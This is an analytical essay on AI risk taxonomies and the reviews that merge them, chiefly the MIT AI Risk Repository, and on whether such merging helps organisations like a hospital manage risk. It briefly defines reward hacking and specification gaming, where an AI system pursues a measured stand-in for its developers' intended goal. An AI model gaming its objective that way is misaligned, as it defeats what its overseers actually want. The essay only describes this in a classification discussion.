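# Do reviews that merge AI risk taxonomies improve risk management?

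## AI risk taxonomies, the reviews that merge them, and what improvement would mean

An AI risk taxonomy is a published scheme that sorts the risks of artificial intelligence into named categories. A simple one might divide a privacy and security category into leaks of personal information and attacks on the AI system. The risk that a chatbot will repeat a customer's home address would fall under leaks. Taxonomies often form one part of a longer document that also sets out procedures for managing risk. "Framework" is a broader term for any structured document that categorizes risks, sets out procedures for managing them, or does both.

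*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 74 documents that classify AI risks, all but five of them published after 2020. The exact number of such documents is unknown, but 74 is a minimum because the team excluded those not in English and those limited to one industry, place or kind of risk.

There are so many AI risk taxonomies partly because their writers had different purposes. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares government and company policies. It finds that governments describe harms to society in general terms and seldom mention anything as specific as a language model that encourages self-harm. Company policies do, because companies have to tell customers which uses of a product are prohibited. Companies also fit these policies to the laws of the countries where they operate, so some policies list "subverting state power" as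 a risk category. Academic researchers have mostly built on earlier academic papers and often missed the latest laws and company rules. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work for an auditing firm, based the categories in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* on what an auditor can test. Different purposes can require different categories, since one that works well in a customer contract may be useless for designing a test.

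AI risk frameworks differ in their names, boundaries and coverage, which makes their results hard to compare. People in the field call this problem fragmentation. Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that regulators cannot readily compare two auditors' findings, and that clients cannot tell how much an audit has covered.

### Crosswalks and consolidations

The lighter remedy is a crosswalk, a table that matches one framework's categories to another's and leaves both in place. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from IBM, contains many small crosswalks. Its entry for hallucination, where a model produces false content, lists as related risks "confabulation", from the framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and "overreliance", from a list of security risks by OWASP, a software-security foundation. Confabulation is another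 name for hallucination, while overreliance concerns the people who trust a false answer rather than the model that produced it.

A careful crosswalk between risk frameworks grades how closely their categories match. Galdon Clavell and colleagues match one risk, the leak of personal data, to seven outside frameworks and label each match exact, close or narrow. These labels still depend on judgment. One match is labelled exact even though the outside framework's category also includes private facts that a model correctly infers without a leak. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that most crosswalks pair one safeguard with another without considering whether the two documents have the same legal status, govern the same parties or define risk the same way. A company that meets a voluntary standard could follow the crosswalk to the matching article of the EU's AI Act and wrongly conclude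 that it has complied with the law.

Consolidation goes further by merging several taxonomies into one list or one common set of categories. A meta-review is a review of other frameworks or reviews, and it is the most systematic way to consolidate taxonomies in this field.

### How researchers built the AI Risk Repository

The largest consolidation is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland maintain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's public page for the project, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, lists three parts: a database of risks, a taxonomy of their causes, and a taxonomy of the domains where they do harm.

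The team first searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers on 4 April 2024. They looked for records that combined a term for AI with a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and a word such as "risk" or "harm". They also checked the papers cited by those they had accepted, checked the papers that cited them, and asked experts what was missing. These steps produced 17,288 unique records.

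Two reviewers then screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from each reviewer decision and moves the records most likely to be relevant up the list. One of their conditions for stopping was finding 50 irrelevant records in a row. They screened 7,945 records and did not look at the other 9,343. Such a rule can miss relevant papers, and it nearly missed one of four that the team already regarded as essential, because the program ranked it several thousand places down. After the reviewers switched to a different machine-learning model, the paper appeared within the first two records.

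Of the 91 documents read in full, 43 qualified. The team has since considered another 122 recommendations from experts, framework authors and a public form, and accepted 31, which brings the total to 74 in the March 2026 version. The database search supplied only 21 of the 74, while 40 came from recommendations. So the Repository began with a systematic search, but its coverage now depends a good deal on who sends in recommendations.

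Five researchers then copied each document's risk categories and subcategories into a spreadsheet, keeping the original wording and page number. The resulting database lists 1,725 risks, but this figure counts entries, so the same danger can be counted more than once. If a dozen documents each have a category for privacy, the database has at least a dozen entries for privacy. A document's broad heading can also get its own row, in addition to the rows for the narrower items beneath it.

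To sort the entries, the team used a method known as best-fit framework synthesis. It means taking an existing taxonomy, trying to file the entries under it, changing the categories where entries do not fit, and repeating until they do. For causes, the team began with a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. After three rounds they had three questions to ask of each risk:

- Does it come from a decision or action by a human, by an AI system, or by neither clearly?
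- Is it an expected result of pursuing a goal, or an unexpected one?
- Does it arise before the system's deployment or after?

The team started its list of domains from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas. Many entries did not fit, especially those about failures of AI systems, attacks on them, and competition or weak governance among the people building them. The final version has seven domains divided into 24 subdomains, each of which is one kind of hazard or harm.

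| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
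| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Centralization of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

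Every risk is classified under both schemes. For example, if a person uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, the cause is human, intentional and after deployment, and the subdomain is "disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale".

The team could place 1,480 entries by cause and 1,506 by domain, or about 63 per subdomain on average. The rest were too vague or were not risks at all. One source, for instance, listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation might be a danger. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the sorting. They started from an existing taxonomy, so they interpreted everyone else's categories in its terms. Also, a single reviewer coded each entry, and no formal study has yet tested whether outsiders would classify the same risk the same way. This second weakness matters for a common vocabulary because two hospitals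 or two auditors who sort risks differently will not have comparable results, however good the headings are.

### Two other consolidations

AIR 2024 merges policies instead of papers: eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. The researchers read them line by line and didn't use language models, which they feared would hallucinate categories. Where two policies described the same risk in different words, they combined them. For example, OpenAI's policy forbids tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional, and Google's policy for its Gemma models forbids unlicensed practice in the same fields, so these share categories. Google's policy also mentions accounting and government services, which no other developer's policy did, so those became separate categories. The resulting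 hierarchy has four levels, with 314 specific risks grouped into 45 categories, then 16, then 4.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* merged duplicates and the Repository kept them, so their counts of 314 and 1,725 don't show which list covers more. AIR 2024 also leaves out the documents in which companies set conditions for releasing a powerful model. The company side of its taxonomy mostly lists what customers may not do.

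IBM's AI Risk Atlas grew out of a white paper by the company's AI Ethics Board and draws on research, real incidents and expert opinion. Bagehorn and colleagues sort risks by whether they originate in the input, inference (the model at work), the output, or outside the technology. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) lists a fifth group for agentic systems, which take actions on their own. IBM wanted to give companies a shared vocabulary for working out which risks apply to a particular use.

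The Atlas has companion software that stores crosswalks and lets a user move between taxonomies. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software contains nine taxonomies. According to IBM's *Concepts*, it includes both the Repository and AIR 2024, so the Atlas's software now contains the other two consolidations.

### Where a taxonomy enters risk management

Risk management is the cycle in which an organization works out what could go wrong, judges how much it matters and does something about it. The usual reference is *Risk management* (2018), a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), better known as ISO 31000. The guidelines apply to any kind of risk in any organization, but organizations can't be certified for following them. ISO has a third edition in draft.

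A hospital might consider buying an AI triage tool, which reads patients' symptoms on arrival and ranks how urgently each one needs a doctor. Under ISO 31000, the hospital would go through five steps.

1. Scope, context and criteria. The hospital settles what it is assessing (this tool, in this emergency department) and how much risk it will accept. It might decide, say, how many urgent cases the tool may rank as routine before that is too many.
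2. Identification. Staff find and describe what could go wrong. The tool might underrate heart attacks in women, or nurses might stop questioning its rankings.
3. Analysis. For each of these, staff estimate how likely it is, how bad the consequences would be and how well existing safeguards work.
4. Evaluation. They compare those estimates with the criteria from the first step and decide whether to act.
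5. Treatment. The hospital picks a response, such as a second check by a nurse or a decision not to buy, carries it out, and asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the hospital tries something else.

Consultation, monitoring and record-keeping run alongside all five, and in practice people go back and forth between the steps.

Organizations use taxonomies directly in the second step, identifying risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the Repository's lead author, Peter Slattery, describes two ways to do this. An organization can work from risks that others have already documented in taxonomies or repositories, or it can ask experts and the people affected open questions. The paper also mentions taxonomies in its discussion of scope, where an organization has to imagine how people might misuse a system,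 but there too a taxonomy only provides a list of things that might go wrong.

The other steps need information that a general list does not contain. The Repository has no likelihoods or severities, and it could hardly have the ones this hospital needs, because the chance that a triage tool misses a heart attack depends on the tool, the patients and the nurses on shift. The hospital also sets its own criteria. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", so a heading such as "overreliance and unsafe use" is only a prompt until somebody connects it to an objective, for instance that no patient with chest pain waits more than ten minutes. Any effect a merged list has on analysis, evaluation or treatment comes mainly through the risks people found during identification.

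### Five levels of effect

People who call a risk list influential can mean very different things, so it helps to separate five levels of influence, each further along than the last. Suppose the hospital's safety officer comes across the Repository.

1. People know the list. She reads about it and bookmarks the page, and nothing else happens. Website visits and citations are evidence of this much.
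2. People reuse it. She copies the 24 subdomains into the form that the hospital fills in for every software purchase. Slattery and colleagues recommend something close to this, a checklist for design reviews. The evidence here is documents that borrow the categories.
3. It changes which risks people find. The purchasing committee reaches "unequal performance across groups", asks the vendor for results by patients' first language, and learns that the vendor tested the tool only on fluent English speakers. This counts only if the committee would otherwise have missed the problem, and a committee with an experienced triage nurse on it might have asked anyway. To find out, one has to compare people who have the list with people who do not.
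4. It changes decisions. The hospital makes the purchase conditional on a new test, or has a nurse rank every patient who needs an interpreter. If the committee records the finding and then signs the same contract on the same terms, the effect stopped at the third level.
5. It reduces harm. Fewer urgent patients wait too long than would have done without the list. Only patient outcomes can establish that, along with some way of estimating what would have happened otherwise.

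Any step between the review and better risk management can fail. For example, the officer's form may come back with "not applicable" in all 24 rows. The review can also make risk management worse if the committee spends its one meeting on the full list and has ten minutes left for the three risks that matter most in an emergency department. Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier researchers' warning that a taxonomy can give a misleading sense of completeness, which could happen with a triage tool. The Repository's team excluded single-sector taxonomies and suggests that users in a narrow field such as medical diagnostics might do better with a specialized one.

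Evidence is also much easier to get at the bottom of the scale than at the top. A download takes a second to log, while a change in waiting-room deaths might take years to detect and longer to explain. This makes it tempting to use download counts as a substitute for evidence about deaths.

Whether merging taxonomies reduces fragmentation and whether it improves risk management are separate questions. Merging reduces fragmentation if authors settle on common categories and a regulator can compare two audits. It improves risk management if it has effects at the third level or above. Either can happen without the other. Every auditor in Europe could adopt the same 24 headings and still test badly, and a single hospital could catch a dangerous flaw because of one line on a borrowed form even if the people who write frameworks agreed on nothing.

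## The case that a merged list reduces confusion and missed risks

Slattery and colleagues argue that merging taxonomies reduces confusion, because people who share terms can compare results, and reduces missed risks, because people who share a list overlook less. Their premises are that frameworks use words inconsistently, that any single framework leaves gaps, and that without a common base every new team repeats the same search. There is good evidence that these problems exist, but less evidence that the Repository solves them.

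### One word for several risks, several words for one

People often assume that two things are the same because they share a name, which psychologists call the jingle fallacy, or that two things differ because their names differ, which psychologists call the jangle fallacy.

The team's jingle example is "privacy". In one framework, the word means a model's ability to leak sensitive training data, and in another it means freedom from government surveillance. Suppose two firms audit a hospital's triage tool and both report no privacy problem. One firm tried to extract patient records from the model, while the other checked whether the police could use the tool to track people. Their reports seem to agree, but the firms tested for different risks. The Repository separates the two meanings, putting leaks under "compromise of privacy" and surveillance with disinformation in the domain for malicious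 actors.

As an example of jangle, the team lists "Goodhart's law", "specification gaming", "reward hacking" and "mesa-optimization" as names for one phenomenon, in which an AI system pursues a measured stand-in for the goal its developers had in mind. Many specialists would object to including mesa-optimization, which usually means that training has produced a model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, whether or not that goal is the intended one. Reward hacking doesn't require this inner search, since a very simple program can exploit a badly written score. Merging the two terms would create a jingle problem by giving one name to different things. NIST's "confabulation" and IBM's "hallucination" are a clearer example of jangle.

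Previtali and Furtado, both practising lawyers, write in *Naming the unseen* that the number of frameworks can leave professionals "more confused than confident", because overlapping terms and inconsistent categories make risks hard to compare.

Common headings cure this only if different people file the same risk under the same heading. The Repository's team has not formally tested whether outsiders do. Such a test would measure what statisticians call inter-rater reliability. Researchers would collect risks that are not already in the database, give them to auditors or safety officers who had no part in building it, and have each person sort them alone. They would then count how often the sorters agreed and correct for luck. A common measure for two sorters is Cohen's kappa:

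kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two people sorted risks at random, but used the 24 subdomains in the same proportions as the Repository's entries, they would agree about 5% of the time, or about 17% if they used only the seven domains. Two auditors who agreed on 60 of 100 risks at the subdomain level would therefore have a kappa of about 0.58, which is respectable, but their reports would put the other 40 risks in different subdomains.

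Where the auditors disagreed would matter more than the average. If they kept disagreeing about the same two headings, the team could rewrite the definitions. A good test of the claim that the Repository reduces confusion would also need a comparison group that sorted the same risks with another framework.

The closest thing to such a test used a language model. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues gave GPT-4o the definitions of the seven domains and had it sort entries that the Repository's team had already coded by hand. The model chose the same domain 83% of the time, far more often than chance would explain. In many of the mismatches, either choice was defensible. For example, one entry describes a system that works perfectly but is used for something its creators never intended. GPT-4o classified it as malicious use, while the team had put it under system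 failures.

This is encouraging, but it shows that a model can reproduce the team's choices among seven broad domains. Two hospital officers choosing among 24 subdomains have a harder job. The domains also overlap by design. A risk can belong to several, but the team files each entry under the most relevant one, and outsiders might disagree about which one that is.

The team's best reply is that anyone can check its work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative links every entry to its source, so a user who doubts a classification can read the original and reclassify it. Written definitions also let people discover that they disagree about a category, which the two privacy auditors could not easily have done. However, the project itself uses the same numbers for different categories. On the public website, subdomain 4.2 is fraud and 4.3 is cyberattacks and weapons, but the journal paper reverses them.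 If an auditor writes "no findings under 4.2", a reader could take that to refer to either category, depending on which version they consult.

### Gaps in single frameworks

Slattery and colleagues checked which of the 24 subdomains each document mentions. No document mentions all of them. The counts range from 1 to 20, with an average of 8. Even the most common subdomain, unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, is missing from more than a third of the documents. Only 7% mention multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, and only 3% mention AI welfare, the possibility of people mistreating AI systems capable of suffering.

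ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported in 2024 that the 43 documents in the first version of the Repository covered 34% of its 23 subdomains on average, and that the broadest covered 70%. The average is now 33%, and the broadest document covers 83%. Slattery told ITPro that he worried about decision-makers who unknowingly consult incomplete overviews and "develop collective blind spots".

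But a framework with one purpose can be right to leave things out. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, covers only multi-agent risks, 1 of the 24 subdomains, and ties with one other document for the lowest score. Yet the Repository's description of that subdomain relies mainly on this report. By contrast, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) covers 20 subdomains. It is designed for people who write standards to cut and paste from, and they need breadth.

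The team can partly answer this, because its screening rules excluded narrow documents and most of those left aim to be broad, though Hammond's report got through. A better answer is that a writer can have good reason to omit a risk that a reader needs to know about. By the team's coding, AIR 2024 covers 11 subdomains, none of them in the domain of system failures. That may suit a study of what government and company policies restrict, but it would not suit the hospital, whose main worry is that the triage tool will rank a heart attack as routine.

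Rao and colleagues extracted risks from model cards, the documents developers publish alongside their models, and sorted them using two taxonomies, an earlier one from Google DeepMind and the Repository's. The DeepMind taxonomy has no category for system failures, and over 62% of the risks ended up under representation and toxicity, some of them because no category fit them better. With the Repository's taxonomy, 44% went under discrimination and toxicity and 37% under system failures. A developer reading the DeepMind results would have thought that people in the field worried mostly about bias and offensive content.

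But one added domain accounts for that improvement, and two of the 74 documents are enough to cover all 24 subdomains, according to the team's own coding. The 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, which the team started from, covers 13, and a 2025 taxonomy by Risto Uuk and colleagues covers 18. (Uuk is also a co-author of the Repository.) IBM's AI Risk Atlas could replace Weidinger's. The gaps therefore look easier to fill than the average of 8 suggests. However, a document counts as covering a subdomain if it contains a single relevant entry, so the two may treat some subdomains very thinly. Nobody could have known which two to pick, also, without first comparing all the documents.

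The 7% figure for multi-agent risks also needs care. Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a law firm's summary, notes that the team added this subdomain in the update that brought the total to 65 documents. The five documents that cover it are all among the last 14 on the list. Researchers may have only recently begun to write about the subject, or the team may have filed passages from older documents under other headings because this one did not exist yet. Unless the team rechecked the older documents, the figure does not separate these two explanations.

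People who rely on one framework will usually miss whole kinds of risk, and they can't tell from the framework which ones. Whether a gap matters depends on what they are doing. A hospital loses nothing if its form has no row for AI welfare, but it should be able to see that it left the row out.

### Work that others need not repeat

Slattery says in VentureBeat's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks* that before the Repository, researchers like him had to either spend a long time reviewing scattered literature or use a few existing frameworks and risk missing something. A hospital or a small auditing firm is unlikely to repeat his team's search. The team also hopes that people planning new taxonomies will see which subjects others have already covered many times and focus on neglected ones.

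Slattery and colleagues propose uses for four groups:

- Developers could go through the 24 subdomains in design reviews and use the categories to organise a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Those worried about dangers during development could start with the 13% of entries that arise before deployment.
- Regulators could use the entries as examples to pin down vague legal terms such as "harm" and "high-risk AI systems", and the shared vocabulary in international negotiations.
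- Auditors could build an audit around the seven domains and turn individual entries into test scenarios. The organisation under audit could show due diligence by recording how it dealt with each relevant subdomain.
- Researchers could combine findings from studies that use different terms, and look for subjects that few people have examined. MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks* adds teaching and professional training.

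All of these are proposals from the people who built the database, and evidence of actual use is another matter.

A shared database saves the work of searching and sorting, but less of the work that follows. An auditor who picks the entry "AI systems may leak personal data" still has to decide which data to test for, how to try to extract it, and how much leakage is too much. If a reviewer misfiled an entry, everyone who copies the database also copies the error, and checking the quotations uses up some of the time that copying saved.

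A merged list also needs upkeep. The Repository's team reviews suggested documents twice a year and promises to announce on its website if the Repository ever becomes a static archive. A one-off hospital checklist can go a year without updates, but that is too long for an auditor who relies on the list to keep up with new kinds of AI agent.

These limits reduce the work the Repository saves, but they don't refute the premise. A hospital that discards 20 of the 24 subdomains in an afternoon still spends far less time than it would on a literature search.

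### Directing regulation by counting entries

One of the proposals for regulators goes further than its premises support. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use training requirements to address the 37% of risks that come from human decisions (38% elsewhere in the paper), and technical standards to address the 42% that come from the actions of AI systems. These percentages are shares of entries in the database, so they measure how often framework writers attributed risks to each cause. That frequency doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous the risks are.

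The number of entries a document adds to a merged list depends on how finely it divides its subject. A document that lists ten varieties of offensive content adds ten entries, while one that covers engineered pandemics in a single paragraph adds one. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that nine new documents added about 600 entries in April 2025 and another nine added about 200 in December.

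The effect is visible when the share of entries stands next to the share of documents that mention each subdomain at all:

| Subdomain | Share of entries | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 60% |
| False or misleading information | 3% | 37% |
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 7% |

Toxic content has more entries than weapons and mass harm, but only about half as many documents mention it. False information and multi-agent risks have equal shares of entries, but five times as many documents mention false information. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to how many authors worry about a risk. Even if every author worried about it, we still wouldn't know how likely or severe the harm was, and the Repository records neither.

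The shares also change when the team adds documents. MIT Sloan reported in 2024 that authors attributed 51% of the risks to AI systems and 34% to humans. By 2026 the figures were 42% and 38%, so the gap had shrunk from 17 percentage points to 4. A regulator who divided a budget by the 2024 figures would have had to divide it again, even without new evidence about what AI systems or people do.

The team recorded causes as each document presented them. The documents attribute 71% of the entries on unfair discrimination to an AI system and only 13% to humans. Yet people choose the training data and decide to use the system for hiring or lending. "The model discriminates" and "the company trained the model on biased records" can describe the same event, but the first would be counted as caused by AI and the second as caused by humans.

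The proposed remedies don't match the causes well either. About 23 of the 38 percentage points attributed to humans are intentional, and much of that is deliberate misuse. Training requirements might help a nurse who trusts a triage tool too much, but they won't stop a fraudster from using a cloned voice to steal money. A technical safeguard in the voice software might prevent that.

Rao and colleagues compared an earlier version of the Repository with the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI, and found that the mix of risks differed. Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the Repository's entries but 4% of incidents, while misinformation made up 6% of entries but 13% of incidents. Regulators shouldn't just switch to counting incidents, because, as Rao and colleagues point out, slow harms such as growing inequality are hard to trace and seldom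 make the news.

Journalists misread the shares almost at once. ITPro summarised the 2024 figures as "it's the machine's fault and we didn't know this would happen until it did". Boing Boing's *MIT's AI risk database exposes 700 ways AI could ruin your life* (2024) reported that developers and others had "spotted" just 10% of the risks before deployment. That figure was the share of entries in which the danger *arises* before deployment, regardless of when anyone noticed it.

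Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the right balance of attention between risks before and after deployment would depend on evidence about how frequent and severe those risks are, which their review did not cover. The same caution applies to the split between risks caused by humans and risks caused by AI, so they should have left the percentages out of their advice to regulators.

The causal categories can still help a regulator who applies them to one risk at a time. For example, nurses who stop questioning a triage tool do so unintentionally and after deployment, so training is a plausible remedy. This is true whatever share of the database such cases make up.

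## The case that a merged list is one more framework

The Repository's team merged 74 documents, and all 74 are still there for people to use, now with the Repository beside them. Sceptics can start from that count. The reasons why so many frameworks existed in the first place are still at work, and a merged list does nothing to remove them. As an argument, it runs:

1. Merging removes older frameworks only if somebody has the power to retire them, and the authors of a voluntary review have no such power.
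2. Frameworks serve different users and different laws, so their owners cannot drop them in favour of a common one.
3. Researchers gain more by publishing a new taxonomy than by adopting an old one, so new ones keep appearing.
4. The merged list therefore joins the pile instead of replacing it.

Researchers have argued for the second premise in print. The first and third are reconstructions, included because the conclusion doesn't follow without them. Some published evidence bears on these two, but the people who published it were making other points.

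### Why the older frameworks stay

Merging frameworks into one list doesn't withdraw the originals. If Slattery's team copies NIST's categories into a spreadsheet, NIST can still publish them, and a government department can still ask its suppliers to follow them. By contrast, ISO can withdraw one edition of ISO 31000 when it publishes the next, and a parliament can repeal a law.

Even an official body may not be able to create consensus on how to describe AI risks. Burges Salmon points out that NIST drafted a taxonomy of AI risk in 2021. According to *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), by Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues, the draft was meant to encourage consensus on terminology. Dozens more taxonomies have appeared since. One draft doesn't prove much, but NIST was better placed than a university team to get people to agree.

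Still, the first premise is too strong. Frameworks can fall out of use without anybody retiring them, if auditors and companies move to a better one. A careful sceptic would say that the older frameworks will survive unless someone retires them or their users leave. The sceptic then has to explain, in the second premise, why the users won't leave.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) provide the best published support for this view. Their paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advises governments and companies on when a risk from an AI model becomes unacceptable. They first tried to fix the inconsistency between taxonomies by compiling existing ones and by drawing on databases that included the Repository and AIR 2024. They then decided that the differences were useful and abandoned the search for "an elusive universal taxonomy". Although they already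 had the merged list, they wrote another with eight categories of their own, including cyberattacks, deception and discrimination.

Their reason is that people in different positions see different risks in the same fault. Suppose a model hallucinates. Its developer may worry about the brand, and a company building on the model may worry that it can't correct the fault because the training data is secret. A user may worry about relying on a false answer, and a newspaper may worry that the public will stop trusting anything it reads.

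This is true, but it isn't much of an argument against a common list, which could include all four. Raman and colleagues also want taxonomies to reflect national and organisational attitudes to risk. That conflates what a risk is called with how much of it people will accept. In ISO's cycle, an organisation decides how much risk to accept when it sets its criteria, and two countries could share the heading "false or misleading information" while tolerating very different amounts of it. Raman and colleagues grant that a standard taxonomy would have "immense benefits" for comparing risk assessments.

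Their survey of company policies contains a better reason. In the versions they reviewed, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously. OpenAI also tracked persuasion. Anthropic left it out, explaining in a footnote that the capability was not yet well enough understood to include in its "current commitments". A category in one of these frameworks commits the company to test for something before release, and to hold the model back or strengthen its safeguards if the results are bad enough. A company that adopted all 24 of the Repository's subdomains in such a document would be making the same commitment about environmental harm and AI welfare. Categories in a law also create obligations, since someone can be fined for what falls under them. Companies and lawmakers therefore can't replace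 their categories with someone else's just for tidiness.

*Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* (2024) argues that taxonomies vary with their authors' priorities, the kind of system and the jurisdiction, and that even a well-designed general taxonomy needs refining for local use. But it also finds that taxonomies of AI harms roughly agree on the main types. Raman and colleagues similarly say that the documents they compared from NIST, the EU and the UK list similar outcomes in different words. If so, an owner could keep its own document and still tag each category with a shared label. The second premise is therefore a good reason to expect the separate documents to survive, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep using different terms.

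### Why new ones keep coming

The third premise is plausible given how academic credit works, though no survey of researchers' motives supports it. Slattery and colleagues built two taxonomies and chose the starting point for each partly by how often other papers had cited it. Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy had 116 citations, and Weidinger's was among the most cited in the review. A researcher who classifies risks under Yampolskiy's headings adds one citation to Yampolskiy's total but earns no comparable credit for reusing them.

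Yet people also write new taxonomies because they find real faults in the old ones. In October 2024, two months after the Repository's launch, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* objected that the Repository doesn't separate causes from effects. The causal taxonomy is supposed to hold the causes, but the domain taxonomy also has some, such as "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The paper proposed two new taxonomies, one for harms and one for the sources of risk.

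The objection is fair. If a triage tool ranks a heart attack as routine, the incident fits most naturally under "lack of capability or robustness", which describes what was wrong with the tool. None of the 24 subdomains is simply for injury to a patient. According to Rao and colleagues, Abercrombie and colleagues had a different complaint. They thought most taxonomies were written for researchers and policymakers and were hard for the public to follow, so they wrote a plainer one and added categories for physical and psychological harm.

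Ambition and dissatisfaction with existing taxonomies would both lead people to publish new ones, so the steady supply doesn't show which motive is at work. The sceptic's argument doesn't depend on the motive, because anyone who finds a fault in a taxonomy can publish an alternative but needs its creator's consent to change the original.

The Repository also includes rival frameworks, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* is now one of its 74 documents. The launch paper by Slattery and colleagues lists "informing the development of narrower or more specific taxonomies" among the Repository's uses, and gives misinformation risks in the EU as an example. By 2026 the team hoped to reduce duplication. The two aims are compatible, but helping people write new taxonomies is an odd way to end up with fewer. Counting new taxonomies would show whether they are in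 fact appearing more slowly.

One exchange shows how little a merged list may settle. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues ended an article on AI policy with four milestones for the field. The first was a taxonomy to ensure that important risks are well represented, although the Repository already existed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) replied that this milestone was arguably met, and that if the Repository isn't a workable taxonomy of risks, "it is unclear what would" be. Its lead author, Stephen Casper, has an interest in that answer because he also co-wrote the Repository. But he has a point, since Bommasani's group gave no standard for when a taxonomy would be good enough. Without one, people can keep asking for another taxonomy indefinitely.

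### How a long list can mislead

A second criticism is that people who work through a very long list may conclude that they have thought of everything. This criticism would hold even if no other framework existed.

The usual source for this worry is Koessler and Schuett (2023), *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, which reviews techniques that AI developers could borrow from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Taxonomies are one of only three techniques, out of the ten they assess, that they "strongly" recommend, chiefly because organisations without a structured approach will probably miss risks. But they warn that a taxonomy is almost never complete, so a company shouldn't rely on just one. They advise keeping at least two complementary classifications of catastrophic risks and several more for the sources of those risks, and revising them all every three to six months.

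The phrase "misleading sense of completeness" is Ziosi and colleagues' paraphrase of Koessler and Schuett, and it goes further than the caution in Koessler and Schuett's own chapter on taxonomies. Examining a list can show that it has gaps, but whether readers forget about them is a psychological question that takes experiments to answer.

The advice to keep two lists counts against relying on a single merged list, but also against the sceptic's objection to adding another framework. If every taxonomy misses something, having several gives the field a safeguard that a single standard would not. But the second list has to be able to include risks the first one missed, which is a problem for a merged list because it is compiled from existing lists.

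Suppose two teams at the hospital separately write down what could go wrong with the triage tool. Each lists 20 risks, and 10 appear on both lists. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake:

estimated total = (first list × second list) / overlap

That gives 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 risks. The teams have found 30 different ones between them, so about 10 are still missing. Now suppose the second team had read the first team's list before starting, and 16 risks appear on both. The estimate falls to 25, of which the teams have found 24. Their lists look nearly complete only because one team copied from the other. The formula assumes that the lists are independent and that every risk is equally easy to spot, and neither is true of published AI frameworks. Their authors read and cite one another. For instance, the Repository's sources include several closely related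 taxonomies by Weidinger and her co-authors. So when dozens of such documents agree, some of the agreement is repetition and doesn't show that they cover most of the risks.

The way a synthesis is built also makes it inherit its sources' omissions. The Repository's team changed its headings only when an entry didn't fit, so a risk missing from all 74 documents could never prompt a new heading. Koessler and Schuett describe another kind of classification that can go beyond its sources, because it crosses abstract categories to make a grid with boxes to fill. One such scheme for global catastrophes, which mentions AI only in connection with weapons, has a category for the critical system that fails and another for why people didn't prevent it. Koessler and Schuett combine "food chains" with human biases to arrive at a new scenario, in which the food supply comes to depend entirely on AI systems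 that people trust too much, and then collapses. The Repository's causal taxonomy could serve as this kind of grid, but its list of domains, which is the part most people would use as a checklist, can't.

The sources also lean towards certain kinds of AI. Of the 74 documents, 31 are about large language models, generative AI or general-purpose AI, and 27 don't define which kind they mean. Embodied AI, such as robots, appears only among a few rarer terms. A hospital buying a robot to carry medicines would be consulting a list written largely with chatbots in mind. After registering its plan for the review, the team narrowed the sources further by adding a rule that excluded documents about a single category of risk. Such specialist papers are often the first to describe a new danger properly.

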